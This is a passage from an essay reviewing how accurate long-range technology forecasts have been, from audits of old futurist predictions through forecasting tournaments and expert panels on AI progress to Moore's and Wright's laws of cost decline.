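| Use | Communication, measurement and fusion foreseen; barcode scanners and discs apparently not | Insulin and antibiotics named within a year | Ciphers foreseen by a few; secure dealings between strangers missed |
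| Timing | Communication expected too early | Insulin came sooner than Cohen reportedly expected | Hardy's "many years" was about right |
| Scale | Huge bandwidth foreseen | Hardly discussed in numbers | Not foreseen |
| Social effect | Hardly discussed | Accidents feared; weapons set aside, and disputes over food and ownership missed | Not foreseen |

The verdicts in the table depend heavily on the starting dates. If we start the history of public-key cryptography in 1978 instead of 1940, the inventors foresaw its main use in their first paragraph. If we start the history of recombinant DNA with the research on bacterial enzymes in the 1960s, hardly anyone foresaw its use in making insulin. In all three cases, as with fission, people foresaw the main uses soon after someone found the last missing idea, and rarely before.

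All three cases are also famous successes, so they don't show how often early predictions of uses come true. Roe describes a predicted use that failed. In 1956 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues at Berkeley saw hydrogen nuclei fuse without great heat, because particles called muons had pulled them together. This seemed to offer almost unlimited energy, but a muon does not live long enough to set off as many reactions as a power station would need. A physicist listing possible uses of lasers and muon fusion in 1960 might reasonably have ranked cheap power from muons above scanning grocery prices with a laser.

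## Audits of old technology forecasts

To measure how often predictions about technology come true, several researchers have gone back to old documents and checked every forecast they could, including forgotten ones. We cannot work out this rate from histories of famous successes such as the laser.

### How an audit works

An auditor lists the forecasts in a set of documents, discards those too vague to check, and scores the rest against what happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes each step of an audit that Open Philanthropy commissioned from a consultancy. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents with forecasts for at least ten years ahead, including NASA studies, United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and resources.

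The team dropped one of the 17 documents because it only repeated other people's forecasts. They extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and discarded eight as too vague. They found out what had happened for 435 of the remaining 761, usually from at least two sources. They then left out 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years and analysed the other 423.

Of the 435 forecasts that the team could check, 152 were right, or about 35%. The outcomes of the other 326 are unknown, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all of those failed, to 63%, if all of them came true. The unchecked forecasts may well have been right less often than the others, since an event that happens usually leaves a record, while it is hard to prove that something never happened.

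Few events happen in exactly the predicted year, so Mullins's team allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the team used that range instead. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 could be more than eight years out. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was right under this rule.

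The rule treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, and Open Philanthropy points out that this can produce strange results. Suppose someone said in 1964 that a certain vaccine would be available in 2000, and it appeared in 1980. The statement was true, but it counts as wrong under the rule because the vaccine came twenty years early.

Longer forecasts also get more room for error. Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (37%), and concluded that none of these horizons was more accurate than another. But a ten-year forecast had to fall within a six-year window, while a 30-year forecast had an 18-year window. The similar success rates therefore don't mean that people can predict 30 years ahead as precisely as ten.

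### How often the forecasts came true

The earliest of these audits, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), covers predictions made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scoring. Each expert rated each forecast from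 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for one that had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or better. This threshold was fairly strict, because a forecast failed if seven experts gave it 2 and one gave it 3.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite television broadcasts, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. Mullins's team took 32 checkable forecasts from the same book and counted 12 (38%) as right.

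Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that for each innovation one could find somebody responsible who would argue that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%, rather than just thinking that most of them had a good chance. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they could have had by answering 50% to everything.

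*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result. It assessed forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Experts rated the accuracy of each statement, and the average rating was 0.76, which doesn't mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. The paper also reports that 89% of the forecasts named research directions that had materialised or remained promising, but a technology can remain promising for decades without being built. Military forecasts may also be partly self-fulfilling, since armed forces pay for the technologies they expect to need.

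Accuracy varied widely by subject. When Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field had more than about half right. He thought this was because computing and communication equipment was already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. In Kott and Perconti's audit, forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of guns and missiles. Mullins found that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, with only 18% right, compared with 37% for technology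 and 41% for population.

### Trends and experts

Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods as well as subjects, using about 300 technology forecasts that the consultancy had collected for the Pentagon. Quantitative methods, such as projecting a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, but experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

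Mullins's audit, which the same consultancy carried out later, supports only the second half of this conclusion.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Right within the allowed time | Happened sooner or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

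Here the experts did worst, both at predicting whether something would happen and at predicting when. But all except one of their forecasts came from a single document, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1964. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to stop one forceful person from swaying a group. As the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) explains, each expert fills in a questionnaire and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can revise their answers. After several rounds, the organisers take the median answer.

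Gordon and Helmer asked experts to name breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, so they probably received hopes as well as forecasts. Some answers were so loosely worded that Mullins's researchers doubted they had understood them. For example, one predicted that the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. The experts were too hopeful about what would happen, but the events that happened came about six years earlier than predicted on average.

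The forecasts from quantitative trends came from only three documents, and half of their successes came from one NASA study. Without that study, their success rate falls from 49% to 38%, the same as for models. Another of the three was a United Nations study of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Mullins's finding that trends beat experts may therefore mostly reflect that the size of cities is easier to predict than future weapons. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same questions.

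### Two verdicts on futurists

Other auditors have scored individual people, and reached very different conclusions. The software engineer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid selecting people for being right. Many had written too vaguely to score. Among the others, the business author Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right. The physicist Michio Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book, but got 3% right in the part that Luu scored.

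In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, was more impressed by a different group. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved to be taken seriously, so he asked the firm Arb Research to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not mean choosing people known for accurate forecasts.

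Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and scored each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people at the time would have thought obvious. Most predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them that writer's average time horizon. Excluding ambiguous cases, 44% of Asimov's predictions at least 30 years ahead were right, compared with 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17.

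In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine". Gavin Leech of Arb was slightly less positive in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

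Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Karnofsky left out near misses along with ambiguous cases, while Luu counts near misses as misses. If we treat everything in Arb's ambiguous category as a miss, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu would also have thrown out some predictions that Arb marked as right. One, which Luu considers impossible to falsify, was that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. But Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists once near misses are counted. The futurists also made many predictions of radical change within a decade or two, such as Kurzweil's claim in 2001 that life expectancy would soon be rising by more than a year every year.

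Kurzweil is the only one of Luu's futurists whose record Karnofsky also discusses. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu checked the same list and found 4 correct predictions out of 59. Karnofsky relied instead on volunteers who had scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, 52% of their ratings were "false", and false and weakly false ratings together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

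Luu objected to simply adding up the volunteers' ratings, because the volunteers had skipped many questions. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction about 2019 and found that only 3 of 105 were close enough to the top of the scale to count as "true". This seems too harsh, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. By the same method, only 32 (30%) counted as "false".

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and a success rate of 40 or 50% suggests that they can. Luu asked which forecasters to rely on, and a reader in 1964 could not have known which half of Asimov's predictions to believe.

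Luu thinks that people who predict well understand their subject in depth. Luu's examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. Wise, by contrast, found that expertise hardly matters. Luu picked Yegge and the Microsoft leaders from memory because they had been accurate, and admits that this may have biased the comparison. Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, also knew the industry well, but he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

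### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's audit. Most of his objections apply to the other audits too.

Old forecasts were often too vague to score. The RAND experts expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

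Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so an auditor usually cannot tell whether they were overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate failing, and overconfident people may still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true. That is fair, but a reader deciding whether to act on a prediction needs to know how likely it is.

The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem, because anyone can achieve a high success rate by making only safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people with unrealistic opinions. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it doesn't show that he foresees more than Asimov did. For the same reason, a higher success rate in the audits doesn't show that the military forecasters of the 1990s were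 more skilful than Kahn and Wiener.

Mullins calculated, as a baseline, that a random guess would be right 21% of the time, assuming that guesses are spread evenly over 36 years and that the event happens within 59 years. Muehlhauser does not find this convincing, and the figure seems too low for some forecasts and too high for others. A guess that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000 was almost certain to be right, while any date guessed for human hibernation would have been wrong, since nobody has achieved it.

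Mullins also reports that all seven methods in the audit beat guessing, although the experts scored only 17%. The statistical test was for whether a method did significantly worse than guessing. The experts did not, but that is not evidence that they did better.

Muehlhauser doubts that most of the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies later checked the forecasts, and forecasters seldom competed on the same questions. A futurist may do better by making hundreds of bold predictions and advertising the ones that come true than by trying to be accurate. If Muehlhauser is right, the audits may understate how well people could predict with more effort.

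The audits are also weak evidence about what makes a forecast accurate, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. The people who projected trends differed from the RAND experts in their subjects, their questions and probably their caution, and any of these could explain why the trend projectors did better. Finally, Muehlhauser is unsure how far results from old studies apply to his own organisation, because its staff forecast other kinds of events and many have had calibration training.

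The National Research Council argues that a forecast should be judged by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, not by its accuracy. By this standard, the British estimate of a uranium plant's cost was a success, although it was far too low. The standard is sensible for planners, but it is even harder to audit than accuracy, because the auditor has to work out what people would have decided without the forecast.

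### Which findings survive

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident when their results are compared with their own claims, so this finding doesn't depend on a baseline. It is only one case, though, because hardly any of the other forecasters stated their confidence clearly enough to check.

The finding that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than others is better supported, because three audits using different documents and judges reached it. These forecasts may have done better partly because they were easy. Many businesses already used computers in 1967, so predicting pervasive use by 2000 was safer than predicting human hibernation. This matters for deciding how much credit the forecasters deserve, but much less for deciding which kinds of forecast to trust.

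There is also fairly good evidence that the effects of a technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise found that predictions made from 1890 to 1940 were significantly less accurate about effects than about the technology. Arb's figures show the same pattern if we separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

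| | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

These percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. Each row compares predictions by the same writer, so differences in skill between forecasters cannot explain the gap. But the writers may have been bolder when writing about society, and scorers may have found those predictions harder to judge.

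Other findings are less reliable. Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins report that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, among events that happened. This leaves out about 187 of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed, which had not come true, so their error in years can't be calculated. If many of these are just late, forecasters expected things too soon much more often than too late. The evidence on whether shorter-term forecasts are more accurate is mixed. Fye and colleagues found that they were, while Mullins found no difference using a rule for judging accuracy that favours longer-term forecasts.

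Even the better findings apply only indirectly to the impact of research. Most audited forecasts are about what machines could do or how large some quantity would be, and few are about how people or institutions would respond. The forecasters could also choose what to write about, whereas someone judging a new research result has to start from that result. Auditors score only what forecasters wrote down, so a list of laser uses would not score lower for omitting barcode scanners and compact discs.

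Kahn and Wiener's list includes a few forecasts that started from a particular discovery. One was that lasers would have many uses, including measurement, communication, cutting and welding. Albright's judges put it among the four best forecasts on the list. Another was that people would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which the judges put among the four worst. The explosives worked. In 1962 the United States used one to blast a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert, but it gave up the idea in the 1970s, partly because the public objected to the radioactivity.

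## Forecasting tournaments with scored probabilities

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions and many people answer them with probabilities. This avoids most of the problems that make old forecasts hard to audit. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists vagueness first among those problems. An organiser can ask, for example, whether by a certain date a country will declare that it has nuclear weapons and test at least one, which leaves little room to dispute the outcome. Because everyone answers the same questions, nobody can get a better score by choosing easier ones. The organisers can also calculate a baseline, such as the score for always predicting that nothing will change.

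Crowds of forecasters do well over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. AI programs now forecast almost as well as professionals. In the tournament described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. But research often takes decades to have an impact, and hardly anyone has scored forecasts over that long a period.

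### Bombs and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few long-range tests of forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger study of expert judgement, Philip Tetlock asked people who followed world politics how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts did not come due until 2022. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

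India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in time to count, and 9 of the 40 border changes happened. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

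The specialists and the other forecasters both beat the two simple rules, even though the first rule uses the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters.

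*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, also reports a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose an official decides to act whenever a forecast reaches 30%. With the specialists' five-year forecasts, the official would have caught 82% of the true cases and raised a false alarm in 4% of the others. Pakistan was the only country to go nuclear within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of the 11 specialists in 1997 gave it at least 30%. Each threshold produces a pair of figures like this. The AUC is the area under the curve formed by plotting all the pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases caught on the vertical axis.

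The AUC is also the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

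Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster who gave 2% to every country that went nuclear and 1% to all the rest would have a perfect score. Easy cases also inflate the AUC. The 25-year nuclear forecasts covered 42 cases, five of which came true. A forecaster who correctly ruled out 27 of the other 37, but could not tell the remaining ten from the five that came true, would still score (27 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 37, or 0.86.

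The political scientist Paul Poast similarly notes in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that borders and nuclear status change slowly, so if forecasting over such periods is possible at all, it should be possible for these subjects. Tetlock and colleagues agree that they picked these variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. But they reply that the specialists kept their lead when only the harder cases counted. One version of this test kept only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, which proves little, because anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would do well on it. Another version that added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya is more convincing, but the result still depends heavily on three countries and 15 specialists.

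Poast thinks expertise helped with nuclear weapons because building them is so technical that outsiders overestimate how easy it is. Border disputes are easier for a well-read person to follow. Daniel Treisman, another commentator, thinks the causes of border changes are too varied for expertise to help much.

These nuclear forecasts are about the downstream impact of research, since they concern which governments would adopt a technology that physicists had invented. But the bomb was over 40 years old by 1988, and the outcome didn't depend on any new discovery. The results suggest that people who understand a mature technology can predict decades ahead who will adopt it, but provide little evidence about whether people can do this for a technology that is still new.

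Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to score, because officials need to know what an outcome depends on. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major wars, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the major powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace with each other. Poast says the forecast therefore seems "quite accurate", but we can't tell whether Mearsheimer was right, because the condition was never met.

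### The Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, or superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

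The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the Brier scores are:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

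Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible, even though the experts thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. A logarithmic score separates the two groups better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, which comes to 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this kind of score for rare catastrophes because it severely penalizes people who dismiss something that then happens.

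An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But they also underestimated AI's performance on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH has problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the performance AI reached, and the Brier score if we treat each forecast as a yes-or-no question.

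| | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

All four failures happened because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

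The forecasters made the opposite mistake with climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

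The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all these cases, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So there is no simple correction, even within AI, such as assuming that forecasters are always too cautious about technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications.

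### Simple rules, medians and distant risks

Participants in the Persuasion Tournament easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both rules.

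Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat predicting that the trend would continue. Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. If two people give 20% and 60% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but the average of their forecasts, 40%, scores better, at 0.36. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining the forecasts from 1988 and 1997 also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Combining forecasts can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why the median didn't protect against the surprises in AI.

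In the Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and estimates of various long-range risks were all close to zero. The short-range scores therefore did not give the guidance many people had hoped for on whom to believe about distant risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so near-term questions could hardly test their distinctive views.

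Tetlock's older data have a similar limitation. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. But for the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had been more accurate would not change anyone's estimate. The ranking also depends on a single outcome, since the specialists would have scored worse if a war had broken out before 2007.

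### Forecasts of AI since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying regularly in 2025. The panel has already underestimated AI several times.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had expected. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, there were only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

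The panel next underestimated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The evaluator METR estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

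Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue reached $100 billion in July.

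Todd found that the main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This may show little skill at predicting social effects, because a forecast of no change is usually safe.

Forecasters learn from their mistakes, though not always at the same speed. In contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, however, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much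 as experts did. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

Some LEAP forecasts are harder to score. There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, so the panellists estimate when most of the panel will agree that it exists. A forecast of what people will say is easily mistaken for a forecast of what will happen. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to correct its report of another question that asked panellists to predict a judgement of this kind.

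Surveys of AI researchers include more people, but their forecasts usually go unscored. A Rethink Priorities post scored the milestone forecasts from a 2016 survey and found a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than answering 50% to everything. Deciding which milestones AI had reached required some judgement, and changing the verdict on two of them had raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

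Researchers' and the panel's forecasts were least accurate for famous open problems. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like those on the Millennium list in about 2054. The list has seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

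The LEAP panel expected success sooner. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The first two figures are very close to the base rate. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year. If that rate continued from September 2025, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027 (1 − 0.96^2.3) and 19% by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.96^5.3). The experts may not have used this calculation, but their forecasts for the next five years imply that AI would do little to speed up mathematics.

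The panellists who gave low probabilities often mentioned this slow record. They also argued that olympiad problems, which a student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, are very different from problems that can take up a whole career. Some thought AI would need an entirely new design. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to the olympiad medals and to computers' ability to check proofs. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Sceptics could cite the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

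In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. DeepMind had been working on this problem, but the solution came from OpenAI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like this had happened before in the history of science.

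A forecaster who assumed the old rate would continue would have given about a 4% chance that anyone would solve a Millennium problem in 2026. The rules that beat individual forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament work well when the world changes slowly, but fail when a new method changes the rate of discovery.

It isn't certain how the LEAP question will be scored. The Clay institute can award a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years, and some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 because of this rule. A forecast of 10% would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the organisers count the 2026 solutions, but 0.01 if they wait for a prize. Those panellists' low probabilities are little evidence of how fast they expected AI to improve.

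The experts also disagreed a lot about the chance of success by 2030. The median was 20%, but a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. An official who saw only the median would not have known that so many experts thought success might well come within five years.

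## Extrapolating trends in technology and AI performance

In the Persuasion Tournament, few individual forecasters did better than simply extrapolating the current trend. Researchers also have unusually good evidence about the errors of trend extrapolation, because they have tested it on decades of cost data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Apple's M1 Max, in 2021, had 57 billion, so the revised forecast held for half a century. Chip companies planned around the forecast, which probably helped it come true.

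Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost after *t* years and *μ* is its rate of change. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves every seven years.

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aeroplanes depends on how many the manufacturer has already made. Wright's law is

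*p* = *p*₁ × *x*^(−*w*)

where *p*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *x* is cumulative output, the number of units made so far. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, this is 0.8, so a manufacturer whose first aeroplane costs $100,000 makes the second for $80,000 and the fourth for $64,000. Ford's Model T followed this law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

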